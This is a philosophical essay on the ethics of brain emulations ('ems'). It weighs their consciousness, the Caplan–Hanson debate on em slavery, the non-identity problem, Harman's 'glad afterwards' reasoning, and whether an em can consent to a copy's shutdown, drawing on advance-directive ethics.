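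A denial would be equally useless. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg joked, in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, that philosophers will go on bickering until somebody uploads one and asks him how he feels. They would probably go on afterwards too, since the upload of a philosopher who thought software couldn't be conscious would begin by saying so. (It might then change its mind, but so might the philosopher if someone convinced him that he was an upload.)

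This isn't enough to support Caplan's conclusion. If ems' statements can't raise the probability that they are conscious, they can't lower it either, so it stays at 30%. And if ems do feel, their words are good evidence about *what* they feel. As with a human, an em that says it is bored is probably bored and not in agony, unless its owner has copied only people who never complain. So anyone who gives some weight to the possibility that ems are conscious should also give some weight to what they say.

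### Sandberg's case for caution

In his 2014 paper on the ethics of brain emulations, Sandberg considers how much weight to give them. His rule, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, is to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and to "treat it correspondingly".

Sandberg begins with animals. If a researcher pinches a laboratory rat's tail, the rat squeals and runs off, and such treatment is strictly regulated. He asks whether it would be just as bad to put on virtual reality gloves and pinch the tail of an emulated rat. He would give the emulated rat the same protection as a real one unless there was evidence that it wasn't conscious. For example, its internal electrical activity might look nothing like a real rat's, which would suggest that the simulation was poor. Activity like an epileptic seizure might also suggest that it wasn't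 conscious, although he finds that case more worrying.

None of this evidence depends on what the emulation says, which is an advantage with rats and docile emulations. But it would not persuade Caplan or Kent, because it tests whether an emulation is faithful, and they have doubts even about faithful ones.

The difference between the two possible mistakes might sway people who hold this view. If people follow Sandberg and ems feel nothing, they waste some effort being considerate to software, but if they follow Caplan and ems feel what humans feel, they may torture an enormous number of people. With a trillion ems and only a 5% chance that ems are conscious, the expected number of conscious ems is 50 billion, about six times the present human population. Even if Caplan put the chance at one in a thousand, the expected number would be a billion.

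Arithmetic like this can lead to implausible conclusions. There are so many pocket calculators that even a tiny probability of each one suffering could yield a large expected number of victims. Precautionary rules therefore usually apply only above some threshold of probability and require only measures that impose little burden. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), which is about AI in general, objects that the threshold doesn't remove the uncertainty, because nobody can apply the rule confidently if they can't tell with confidence which side of the threshold a system falls on.

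This objection seems weaker for emulations than for most software. An emulation copies a human brain, the one kind of system that everybody agrees is conscious, so most of the uncertainty is about whether consciousness depends on what the system is made of. People disagree about that, but putting the probability that emulations are conscious below one in a thousand would require a much better argument than anyone in this dispute has given.

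The resources needed for precautions are a harder problem, though some precautions would need few. Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers, which would leave out the signals that correspond to pain. Refusing to shut emulations down would take more. He writes that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a human patient, it is wrong to do so to the patient's emulation. Failed experiments might then leave behind large numbers of damaged emulations, which would use up resources with no realistic prospect of a cure.

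A minimal version of the rule would forbid torturing ems but wouldn't require anyone to ask their opinion. As Sandberg words it, though, the rule requires treating a human em like a human, which would mean getting its consent before an experiment and perhaps letting it leave its job. Caplan could accept the ban on torture as an inexpensive precaution and still reject the other requirements, which would cost human owners much of their wealth.

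The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tries to avoid the question of consciousness in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He speculates that physics may prevent anyone from copying a living brain exactly enough to predict what it will do. But anyone with access to an em could copy it exactly and restore it later, which might make deleting it less serious than killing a human, whether or not it was conscious. This approach is sensible for deletion, at least where a backup exists, but it doesn't help with pain. A backup doesn't undo an hour of torture, and whether that hour was bad depends on whether the em felt it.

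### Would people keep ems as slaves?

Caplan predicts that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He thinks sympathy matters so much among humans that the United States wouldn't enslave Canada even if that were profitable. But he expects people to have almost no sympathy for machines, and guesses that they would treat ems worse than they treat mammals, and more like videogame characters. The law would reflect this lack of sympathy. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what the copies woke up to, and with no moral or legal barrier, they would choose whatever was most profitable.

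Caplan thinks that enslaving ems would be profitable. Owners of human slaves never knew exactly how much each could do. An owner who set a quota that only the best tenth could meet, and killed everyone who missed it, would have killed nine slaves in ten. So owners often set lower quotas and offered rewards. With ems, an owner could run a few dozen copies of one worker, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, record what they achieved, and demand the same of every other copy on pain of torture. He could also reduce the need for torture by choosing docile people to copy. Caplan notes that slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers", and he regards emulation as a quicker way to get the same result.

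This surprised Hanson enough that he read up on the economics of slavery. In his Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery*, he treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights, which owners have combined in different ways. Under full control, the owner holds all three and uses the threat of pain to force slaves to do specific tasks they dislike, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Under mixed control, slaves decide many details of their work, seldom suffer deliberate pain and keep some of what they earn, so a few eventually buy their freedom. This arrangement was more common in households and complex jobs. A debtor owes money but mostly chooses where to work and live. Owners have also ransomed slaves, selling the rights back to them or their associates.

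The most profitable arrangement depends on factors such as the cost of watching the worker, the risk of sabotage, and whether the worker knows the job better than the owner. Hanson concedes that full control probably raised output on plantations in the American South. But he expects most em jobs to be complex, so he thinks ems working to repay debts would usually produce more than ems working in terror.

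Hanson adds that even where slavery was common, slaves were usually a minority. They were about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and are about 0.3% of the world's population today. But slaves came mostly from wars, and their numbers usually dwindled between wars because raising children was a slow investment. Ems don't need to be raised, so these figures are less reassuring in their case. Hanson admits that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole sector of the economy, so the extent of slavery would depend on how many jobs slaves would do better.

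Caplan's best-known counterexample is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists worked in fear of execution and quickly built a bomb. He says research on motivating workers is irrelevant because it studies people who can quit. That criticism is fair, but the bomb is only one case, and its builders presumably had other motives, such as patriotism and interest in the physics.

Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, found a weakness in the claim about information. If a human owner checked on his ems once a day, three or four years would pass for them between checks, about as long as a shipowner waited to hear from sailors on the longest voyages. For the fastest managers, the gap would be millennia. The owner could appoint enslaved ems as overseers, but they would need to use their own judgement for years at a time, so he would not fully control them.

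Hanson reports that personality research links docility both with neuroticism, which makes people less productive, and with agreeableness, which makes them more productive. He found no data on docility in slaves. But in his summary of slave prices in the American South, he notes that buyers paid more for a guarantee that a slave wouldn't run away, which is at least closely related to what Caplan means by docility.

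Hanson's other reply, in *Caplan Debate Status*, is that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either be volunteers who expected decent treatment or be killed against their will. This makes it unlikely that the era would begin with slavery, but it doesn't protect later copies, and Hanson offers little assurance that attitudes wouldn't change. In 1994 he had warned that if an upload lost one copy to pirates, millions of copies might end up tortured into slave labour in secret.

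On the whole, Hanson's side of the argument about personality is stronger, because a workforce that never disagreed or took any initiative would be bad at most of the jobs he describes. He is less convincing about freedom. By his own account, the harder it is for workers to change jobs, the more they resemble slaves under mixed control, and an em with a loan to repay and no savings may find it very hard to change jobs.

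### What follows if the forecast is right

Even a perfectly accurate forecast that ems will be enslaved would not show that they lack standing. Caplan calls his scenario "a great outcome" only on the assumption that ems feel nothing. If ems do feel, the same scenario would be horrific, and the forecast would be a reason not to make them at all.

Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The child would carry a hidden device that lets one man, Balthasar, alter its moods and personality or kill it at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everybody reliably does what justice requires, but not in one where people are selfish and enjoy cruelty. An em would be about as vulnerable as the child, since anyone with access to its hardware could rewrite or erase it.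 Whether it is permissible to create one therefore depends on how people are likely to behave. Chomanski hopes that competing institutions could protect ems better than a single authority.

In 1994, Hanson advised integrating ems and not treating them as property. He wrote that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and that slaves and other sharply segregated classes have rebelled. This gives people a reason to treat ems well whether or not ems feel anything, because an unconscious em that behaved exactly like a resentful human could still sabotage a power station.

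Caplan takes the danger seriously when it helps his case against the book. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing humans' property, the chance of a seizure within one human year would be around 40%, because so many generations would pass in that time. He avoids this conclusion by supposing that owners would breed ems for docility, as farmers do with animals. But owners would have to succeed with almost every em they copied. If they might fail, even someone who thinks ems have no inner life has a selfish reason to find out what they want. That reason applies only to ems who could do some damage, so it gives no one grounds to listen to a truly docile em who complains or suffers.

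## Does being glad to exist justify having been created?

Suppose that ems are conscious, that nobody enslaves them, and that nearly all of them truthfully say they are glad to exist. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong thought their creators would still have something to answer for. In a post on the forum LessWrong, he took Hanson's forecast to mean the mass death of uploads who loved life but weren't happy. Hanson could hardly deny that they would love life, since he had predicted that most uploads would come to value it "even when life is hard or short".

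Hanson replied in the comments that any competitive world contains a lot of "death" if the word is defined broadly enough, but that individuals needn't often feel terror at the prospect. It sounded to him as though Armstrong would have preferred that the typical animal, and the typical human in history, had never existed. If so, Hanson said, Armstrong must see people like himself as a rare exception, and would most want people like himself to stay in charge in the future.

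Armstrong replied that he would have preferred those lives to be better rather than more numerous. He would also happily accept a future without mathematicians, men, academics or white people, and without himself or any copy of himself, if that avoided a world with little choice and much death.

Another reader asked Hanson whether people should work to bring about his forecast or avoid it. Hanson said that depended on the alternative, and that people don't really get to choose between such different futures. When the reader asked him to compare it with life now, he said that ems would add trillions of lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, at a similar quality of life, and wrote, "That sounds good to me."

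Hanson compares a world with ems to one without them, while Armstrong compares many ems to fewer, happier ones, so a reader could consistently agree with both. By referring to a similar quality of life, Hanson also assumes away most of what worried Armstrong.

### What staying alive reveals

Hanson had assumed that Armstrong thought his own life worth living. One commenter asked how Hanson could know, and another answered that Armstrong was still alive. She then wondered whether that was enough evidence, and whether her own life had been worth living.

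A middle-aged translator of boring technical texts had a sweet husband and a lovely cat. Looking back over 56 years, she couldn't tell whether the good outweighed the bad, partly because she remembered the bad much better, especially the embarrassing moments. If someone proposed to create another of her to live the same life, she would say, "Why on earth would you want to do that?" But she wasn't about to kill herself, because she had a holiday to look forward to and dying would probably be very unpleasant.

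One reader replied "Revealed preference", presumably meaning that she had answered the question by staying alive. Another objected that some people stay alive to make the world a better place even though they consider their lives not worth living, and claimed to know several such people.

The objection is right, but the translator is a better counterexample than the altruists because her reasons for carrying on are ordinary. Her staying alive shows, at most, that she prefers what lies ahead to dying. It doesn't show that the 56 years were worth having, or that anyone should start another life like hers. Once people exist, their plans, attachments and fear of death give them reasons to continue that nobody has before existing.

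A copy of the translator would have her plans, attachments and dread of dying from its first moment. It would almost certainly choose to carry on, but its maker would learn very little from that choice, because the wish to continue would have been copied from her. Her reluctance to create another of herself is more relevant, but it doesn't quite address the maker's question, which is what the copy's life would be like from then on. The copy would only have to remember the embarrassing moments, not live through them.

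### Wishes that nobody has yet

Granting a wish usually helps because someone would otherwise go without. Before a company creates an em, that em doesn't exist to hope for anything, and no one will be disappointed if the company decides not to create it. The gladness the em would feel is therefore an odd reason for creating it.

The same fact makes it hard for the em to complain. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who imagined the millions of extra lives, discussed a fourteen-year-old girl who wants to have a baby now. If she waits ten years, she can give a child a much better start, but it will be a different child. Suppose she doesn't wait, and her son has a difficult life that is still worth living. He can't say he would have been better off if she had waited, because he would never have existed. Most people think she should wait, but they can't name a child who is worse off because she didn't.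 Parfit called this the non-identity problem. If most people are right, a choice can be a mistake even though the person it creates has no complaint and is glad to be alive.

Ems would complicate the problem. A child conceived ten years later grows from a different egg and sperm, but a company could run the same saved scan this year at subsistence wages or in ten years with free evenings. It seems the same em would exist either way. If so, an em run this year has a complaint that the girl's son lacks, because the company could have given it a better life by waiting. The company can reply "otherwise you wouldn't exist" only if it would never have run the scan on better terms. That may often be true in the economy Hanson describes, because an employer who paid more would lose business to one who didn't.

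Many people also think that a couple do nothing wrong by choosing not to have a child who would be happy, but have a strong reason not to conceive if they know the child would live in agony. Philosophers call this the procreative asymmetry. A well-known slogan for one half of it is that we are in favour of "making people happy" but neutral about "making happy people". In an abstract on PhilArchive, Philip Li suggests that the asymmetry is easier to understand alongside similar ones in prudence and belief.

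If the asymmetry holds, Hanson's trillions of glad ems provide no reason to create them, while any miserable ones provide a reason not to. But applied strictly, this rules out too much. If one em in a thousand were miserable, a trillion ems would include a billion miserable ones, and the other 999 billion would not count in favor of creating the population. By the same reasoning, nobody should have children, since any child might be miserable. Defenders could say that happy lives can make up for miserable ones without being a reason to create anybody, but then they have to explain why happiness can offset misery if it gives no reason to create a happy person.

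The philosopher Christoph Fehige reaches a similar conclusion by considering preferences. In his example, somebody paints a tree in Sydney red and then gives a woman named Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Fehige thinks Kate has gained nothing. On his view, which he calls antifrustrationism, having a satisfied preference is no better than having no preference, and what matters is that no preference goes unsatisfied. Peter Singer suggested a moral ledger that fits this view, in which creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit and satisfying it only cancels that debit.

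An em's wish to exist would then be like Kate's wish about the tree. Its maker creates the wish and satisfies it, which does no net good. The em will also have other wishes, and some will go unmet. Even if it got everything it wanted except free evenings, its life would be a net loss, and it would have been better not to make it. The same reasoning applies to every human who has ever had an unmet wish. Fehige accepts this, but few people would agree that one disappointment makes a delightful life worse than no life at all.

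One can accept the point about Kate without going that far. The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished between satisfying the wants people already have, which he favoured, and producing satisfied wants, about which one could be neutral. Once an em exists and wants free evenings, that want counts as much as anyone's, but nobody needs to create wants in order to satisfy them.

Hemmerich (2023) argues in *Trivially Satisfied Desires* that the opposite view, on which it is good for people to acquire and satisfy new desires, has difficulty with desires that are trivially satisfied. Parfit imagined a drug that makes someone wake every morning with a strong desire for more of the drug, which she can satisfy at once. An employer could similarly give an em a craving for contracts and satisfy it every morning, and on the simplest version of such a theory this would be good for the em.

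### Harman on being glad afterwards

Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, explains how someone can be right to be glad about a wrong decision. She starts with a harmless case in which she is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, realises that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work.

Suppose a couple's baby, Stevie, is deaf, and a cochlear implant would let him understand speech and learn to talk. The couple have deaf friends, and deafness has shaped these friends' interests, friendships and characters. The friends don't wish they had been cured as babies, and their parents don't wish it either. So the couple predict that if they leave Stevie deaf, they will be glad they did, and he will probably be glad too. They conclude that they shouldn't cure him.

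This argument has the same form as the one about the paper, but it is much less convincing. Harman thinks the parents' later gladness is perfectly reasonable, because they will love their grown son as he is. They can admit that things would have gone better with the implant, in every way they ought to care about, and still not wish that he had become someone so different.

She argues that it is a mistake to carry that preference back to a time before they had any reason for it. The reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be worse informed or a worse judge by then, you should have that preference now. A principle like this is plausible for beliefs, because the standard for a belief is always whether it is true, and that standard doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to prefer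 depends partly on whom you love, which does change. For example, the parents of a deaf baby don't yet love the deaf man he might become.

The case of Stevie depends on Harman's view that it is considerably worse to be deaf than to hear, which many deaf people reject. But Harman's argument against the principle doesn't depend on that view, because Parfit's fourteen-year-old girl is another counterexample. If she has a baby now, she will love him and be glad she had him. If she waits, she will have a different child and be glad of that. Having a baby now would still be a mistake, since her life will go so much better if she waits.

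Comparing how glad someone would be after each choice doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and barely makes ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary has the child anyway, she will find it unbearable to imagine the child not existing, whereas if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad that she was sensible. Having the child would leave her gladder, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence, but it would still be the wrong choice.

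An em that was copied thirty subjective years ago will have friends, habits and private jokes that the original never had. It and its friends can reasonably be glad that somebody made it. But none of this was a reason to make it at the time, when nobody loved that em. Harman's list of things that undermine "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning includes attachment to a particular person and an inability to identify with who one would otherwise have been. The em has an extreme form of that inability, since it would otherwise not have existed.

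A critic who accepts Harman's argument can believe everything the em says and agree that it has every right to be glad, while still thinking that the company should not have created it. The worry that employers would copy only those who were going to be glad is different, because it requires the critic to doubt the em's gladness, or at least doubt that it is typical.

Harman's argument also suggests an answer to Hanson's challenge about ancestors. Armstrong replied that his moral theory didn't need to judge past choices, as long as it was consistent about the future. If Harman is right, Armstrong can be glad that his ancestors' hard lives led to him without thinking that anyone should arrange more lives like theirs, so his reply may not be as evasive as it looks.

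An em might still generalise from its own case, arguing that companies should copy everyone they can because it is glad to have been copied, other people ought to be glad of that too, and its case is not special. Harman discusses similar arguments from deaf adults who oppose implants and from people whose parents nearly chose abortion. She says these arguments fail because they wrongly infer what it was reasonable to prefer then from what it is reasonable to prefer now.

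In the case of the paper, though, gladness is a good guide, because she should finish the work for the same reason she will be glad she did, which is that finishing is better. It therefore helps to ask an em what it is glad about. An em that says its work is absorbing and that it sees its friends most evenings has mentioned something its maker could have weighed beforehand, while one that says only that it wouldn't otherwise be here has not.

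In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that a woman deciding whether to become a mother can rationally rely on what other people say about it. She considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they will be thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist. An em asked whether copying is a good idea might similarly be thinking of how glad it is that it and its friends exist. Anyone who asks ems for advice before volunteering for a scan should keep this in mind.

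### The case for counting added lives

People who count added lives as a gain can accept nearly all of this. Harman's examples always include a better option, such as giving Stevie the implant or waiting to have a child. If the choice is between a trillion ems with good lives and no ems at all, there may be no better option, and her argument doesn't show that creating them would be a mistake, only that their gladness can't prove it was right. A total utilitarian doesn't need that proof, since she treats their gladness only as evidence of how well their lives are going.

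She also has a strong answer to the point that nobody misses out if the ems never exist. Suppose a company plans to create a million ems who will be in constant agony. If it drops the plan, none of them will ever exist to feel relieved, but nearly everyone would still think that their agony was an excellent reason to drop it. If misery can count before anyone exists to suffer it, we need an explanation of why enjoyment can't. The asymmetry describes this difference in how people judge the two cases, but it doesn't justify it. Fehige's view does offer a justification, but it implies that the best possible life is no better than none.

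This seems to be the best reply available, and it is hard to answer it by insisting that good new lives are worth nothing. But it doesn't show how much they are worth, or whether it is better to have more lives or better ones. Armstrong could accept the reply and still prefer a billion ems with free evenings to a trillion without them.

*For The People Who Are Still Alive*, an essay on how many happy people a civilisation should create, describes a case where there is one baby in an unhappy region for every 999 in happy ones. The question is whether the happy regions should have ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life, so that a larger share of all babies start life somewhere happy. This would reduce the unhappy share from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000. The author is unsure whether there is any duty to create happy people for this purpose, and cares more that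 most of his future selves are having fun than that there are many of them.

If we simply add up wellbeing, the happy regions would break even at a tenth of the quality and come out ahead at a fifth. Hanson's economy poses the same kind of problem when it replaces one comfortable lawyer with ten poor ones, so it would help to know how much worse a poor life is than a comfortable one.

### Longer or richer

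*For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2025) tried to measure something close to this among humans. In 2024 and 2025, the researchers surveyed nearly 20,000 internet users in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents imagined that they had caught a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug without side effects would give them between 1 and 40 extra years, but its cost would keep them below their country's poverty line for the rest of their lives. In another version, paying for it would halve their household's income.

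The researchers wanted to estimate θ, the fraction of a comfortable year's value that poverty takes away, with being dead counted as zero. A poor year is then worth 1 − θ of a comfortable one. If earlier and later years count equally, someone with D years left should accept poverty in exchange for N extra years when (D + N)(1 − θ) is greater than D, which means θ is less than N/(D + N). So a person with ten years left who accepts the drug for ten more has a θ below 0.5. By varying D and N, the researchers could work out how θ varied across the population.

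The average and the median were both between 0.5 and 1, and the researchers used 0.75 as their benchmark. At that value, a year in poverty is worth a quarter of a comfortable one. Someone with ten comfortable years left would want thirty extra years before agreeing to spend all forty in poverty, which is 1.33 years of poverty for each year of life gained. The estimates were similar across countries, ages and social groups, and showing people pictures of what poverty would mean made little difference.

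Applied to the lawyers, these figures appear to favour Hanson, because ten poor lives at a quarter of the value add up to 2.5 comfortable ones. The exchange would be a loss only if θ were above 0.9. But the survey can't show that a life at subsistence is worth living, because Decerf and colleagues assume that poverty is never worse than death. Their most generous offer was forty extra years for someone with four left, which tests whether θ is below about 0.91. A respondent who refused it would be recorded as having a θ between 0.91 and 1, although she might have meant that she would rather die than be poor. The researchers reasoned that governments can hardly plan as if a poor person's death were an improvement. That is sensible when the poor people already exist, but their reasoning assumes much of the answer when the question is whether to create them.

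The respondents were also in the translator's position. They already had families, plans and a fear of dying, which might have made the drug more attractive. But they were also imagining the loss of a standard of living they were used to, whereas a copy would start out poor and only remember being comfortable. The poverty would be different too. The poverty lines in the survey ranged from $950 a year per person in Nigeria to $16,800 in the United States, and people living below them may go hungry or fall ill. An em at subsistence would not go hungry or fall ill, but it might stop running if it missed a payment.

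The survey is better evidence about how much existing people care about living well. On these estimates, the typical respondent wouldn't accept poverty to double her remaining years, which fits Armstrong's preference for better lives over more of them. But Decerf and colleagues also found that people differed a great deal, and a company that wanted ems to run at subsistence would recruit from the people most willing to take the drug. An average over everyone else would be weak evidence of how good or bad those ems' lives would be.

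## Can one copy consent for another?

Even if everyone agreed to do whatever an em wanted, they would still have to decide which em's wishes to follow, and from what time. Suppose Nora, an em who drafts contracts, has more work than she can finish. In the morning she agrees to let her firm copy her at noon, have the copy clear the backlog while she takes the afternoon off, and switch the copy off at five. At five the copy finishes the last contract and asks to keep running.

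On Monday morning Nora wanted the copy to stop at five, and she may say she still does if the firm phones her. The copy remembers that morning as well as she does, including agreeing to stop, but it now wants to carry on. Under the rule "do what the em wants", the firm has two conflicting answers, even though nobody is lying or confused.

### Death or a lost afternoon

In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, a talk about the em economy, Hanson compares a short-lived copy's life to a forgotten party. Nora's copy can see itself as a new creature with five hours to live and think, "I'm about to die." Or it can see itself as Nora on an afternoon she will forget, and think that it just won't remember.

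If the copy is a new creature, Nora consented to somebody else's death, and her consent counts no more than if she had consented to a neighbour's. We normally let people withdraw their consent to dying right up to the end, so the copy's wish at five o'clock should decide the matter, even though it remembers giving its word and might feel that it should keep it.

If the copy is Nora, nobody dies. She is at home, and she loses only some hours of contract work that she never expected to remember. In the morning she decided what to forget, and the copy is now begging to keep those memories. The firm could reasonably follow the plan. But the copy may know something that Nora didn't know in the morning. Perhaps it spent a break on the phone making peace with her sister, and she would be sorry to lose that.

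The em's own attitude can't settle whose wish binds until the firm decides whose attitude counts. In the morning Nora thought of the ending as forgetting, but by five the copy thinks of it as death.

Hanson expects ems to take the relaxed attitude because it helps them get along in their world and because the ems who take it will make more copies. These reasons support his prediction, but they don't show that the attitude is correct. Asking the ems who carry on wouldn't settle that either. Hanson describes a worker who remembers twenty years of two-hour working days and plenty of leisure. Each day, a thousand copies of him actually worked for two hours, and only one went on to the next day. If asked, this worker will say the arrangement is delightful, but he has no memory of being any of the roughly 7.3 million copies who stopped after their two hours over those twenty years.

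The egoists in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, who don't identify with their copies, would consent to almost anything on a copy's behalf, even without the relaxed attitude. But by their own account, they would be consenting for somebody else. The copy will also have inherited their outlook. Once it learns that it is the copy, it will care about itself and not about the original, and it will see no reason to die for a stranger's convenience. So the people most willing to consent are probably the ones whose copies are least likely to accept death without resisting.

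### Directives signed in advance

Hospitals face a similar conflict. An advance directive is a set of instructions that a person writes while competent, for doctors to follow if she later can't decide for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who identifies deeply with her intellect, thinks life with dementia degrading, and says in advance that she doesn't want doctors to prolong it. Years later she has dementia, no longer cares about her intellect, and enjoys gardening and music. If she catches an easily curable infection, should doctors let her die of it?

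In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) argued that respecting the autonomy of a person with dementia requires following the directive she signed while competent. If the reason to respect choices that seem bad for the chooser is that people usually know their own interests best, a directive has little authority, since people are poor judges of what would be good for them in circumstances they have never met. Dworkin preferred to say that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own character and convictions. On this view, someone who signs a directive is deciding what kind of life she wants to have led, including how it ends. He called this precedent autonomy and accepted its "austere consequences". Even if the patient pleads to live, her autonomy requires doctors to refuse. He allowed that they might have other good reasons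 to give in, but they would still be violating her autonomy.

Another of Dworkin's examples, however, counts against Nora. He imagined a Jehovah's Witness who signs a paper refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while he is in his right mind, Dworkin thought, doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his mind and is still in charge of his life. If an accident has deranged him, they should follow the paper. The earlier decision binds only a later self who has lost the capacity to revise it. Nora's copy plainly still has that capacity, since it has just spent five hours drafting contracts.

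Dworkin's argument also assumes that the patient is the same person before and after the onset of dementia, and he said he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if that were false. So his argument doesn't support holding the copy to what Nora signed. If the copy is the same person as Nora, it is competent to change its mind, and if it isn't, Nora was deciding about someone else's life.

A less scrupulous firm could avoid this by drugging the copy at half past four, so that by five it couldn't follow an argument about its own contract. The copy would then be much more like the patient, and the replies to Dworkin would be relevant.

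According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argued that doctors can affect only a patient's present and future, so it is no use catering to interests she had in the past. Dworkin answered that some interests don't depend on anyone experiencing their satisfaction, which is why it makes sense to look after a dead sailor's beautiful wooden boat for his sake. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy her life and take part in it. *Toward a Humane Death with Dementia* makes a related objection to letting people refuse ordinary food and water in advance, which is that the earlier person's choice is carried out on a frail patient who has no idea why nobody is feeding her.

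Dresser also said in a talk, reported in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Dresser*, that people who write directives may not picture how they would experience life with dementia. Nora may have made a similar mistake, even though she was competent. On Monday morning she probably pictured the free afternoon because she was looking forward to it. The copy remembers looking forward to it too, but was given the contracts instead.

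In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) argues that Dworkin asks too much of patients by requiring that they be able to act on their convictions. She thinks it is enough that they still have some. A woman with moderate Alzheimer's may be too confused to arrange a visit from her family and still care about them deeply. On Jaworska's view, that caring gives her present wishes authority, and other people can arrange the visit. By this standard, even the drugged copy's wish would count, as long as it still valued something, such as its friendships.

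The encyclopedia also describes a view from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock about a person whose mind decays so far that a different being takes her place. If that being is no longer a person, they think she keeps something like a property right over it, presumably much as she has a say over her corpse. But if it is still a person, they hold that nobody else may take over its affairs. On this view, Nora would have such a right over her copy only if the firm damaged it so badly that it was no longer a person.

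### Choosing for someone with other values

Unlike a patient who develops dementia, Nora chose to make a copy, and she could have asked beforehand whether it would still want what she wanted. An afternoon of contracts wouldn't normally be what L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, but learning at noon that you are the copy who stops at five might be. Richard Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) lists the diagnosis of a serious illness among the events that can abruptly change someone's values, and the copy's news is worse than most diagnoses.

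Pettigrew also describes a problem that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised. On one popular test, a government may steer people's choices if they are happy about it afterwards. Suppose officials use subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child against his strong wishes. He comes to love the child so much that when they confess, he is glad they did it. The policy passes the test, but it still seems incompatible with his autonomy. A firm could pass the test too by adjusting its copies at half past four so that they were happy to stop.

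Even if Nora's firm does nothing so sinister, it still has to choose between the values she had in the morning and the ones the copy has at five. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) would use both. He treats a person as something like a corporation of her past, present and future selves. Each self scores every outcome on one scale, and the person should choose the option with the highest weighted average of these scores.

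His main example is Aneri, who must decide whether to join the police or become a conservation officer. Her past and present selves score police work at 2 and conservation work at 6. But police work tends to make people value conformity, so if she joined, her future self would score police work at 18. If she chose conservation, her values would stay the same, so that option is worth 6 whatever the weights. If her future self has weight w, joining the police is worth 2(1 − w) + 18w, which is more than 6 when w is above 1/4. She should therefore join if her three selves each have a weight of a third, which gives about 7.3, but not if her future self has a weight of only a fifth, which gives 5.2.

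Nora's case is much the same, again with invented numbers. Nora in the morning and Nora at five both give 6 to stopping the copy and 4 to keeping it, since the copy would compete for her clients. The copy gives 0 to stopping and 10 to continuing. If the three count equally, stopping averages 4 and continuing averages 6, so the firm should keep the copy running. If the copy's weight is below a sixth and the two Noras share the rest, the firm should switch it off.

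Much therefore depends on the weights. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to you through shared memories, similar values, or sacrifices they made for you. The copy gets more weight because it shares all of Nora's memories up to noon and gave up its only afternoon to do her work, but less because its values have moved away from hers on the point at issue.

Pettigrew counts a self for less as its preferences move further from yours, and he thinks this is an advantage of his account. His example is Fernando, who wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that when he retires he will want his children to have it. However strong the older Fernando's preference is, it can't overwhelm the younger one's. This is attractive in the case of a pension, but for the copy it means that the more desperately it wants to live, the less its wish counts, which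 is hard to accept. Pettigrew also assumes, for simplicity, that every outcome contains the same number of selves, whereas the choice at five o'clock determines whether there will be one more.

Nora might instead try to bind the firm in advance. Pettigrew retells Parfit's story of a young Russian count who will inherit large estates and wants the peasants to have them. He fears that age will make him selfish, so he signs the land over in a document that only his wife can cancel, and she promises him that she won't, even if he asks. Years later he asks her to cancel it. Normally someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit thinks the older count can't release his wife, because in an ethically important sense he is not the man to whom she made the promise.

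Suppose Nora had made a technician promise to ignore the copy's pleas. If the copy is different enough from her that it can't release the technician from that promise, it is also different enough that she had no right to dispose of its life. Her case differs from the count's because he was only giving away land.

### Two people who remember signing

In these human cases, the earlier self is gone by the time the later one objects. Nora, however, still exists alongside her copy, and the two can argue with each other.

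This undermines one of the better defences of directives. The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* replies to Dresser that a person's life is a whole, held together by years of anticipation and memory, and that looking only at the patient's present condition threatens respect for her as a person. That is a good reply when there is one life, but from noon on Monday there are two with the same beginning. Nora's will continue on Tuesday in much the same way whatever happens to the copy, so she can't say that the copy's survival would spoil the end of her life.

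Pettigrew compares a person's current self to a chief executive, who makes decisions for the whole corporation and later hands over to a successor. After noon, when the copy exists, two people hold that position. Both remember signing on Monday morning, so it is unclear why Nora should have the better claim to be the one who signed. She also has a conflict of interest that the author of a directive usually lacks, because she gets a free afternoon and finished work while the copy bears the burden.

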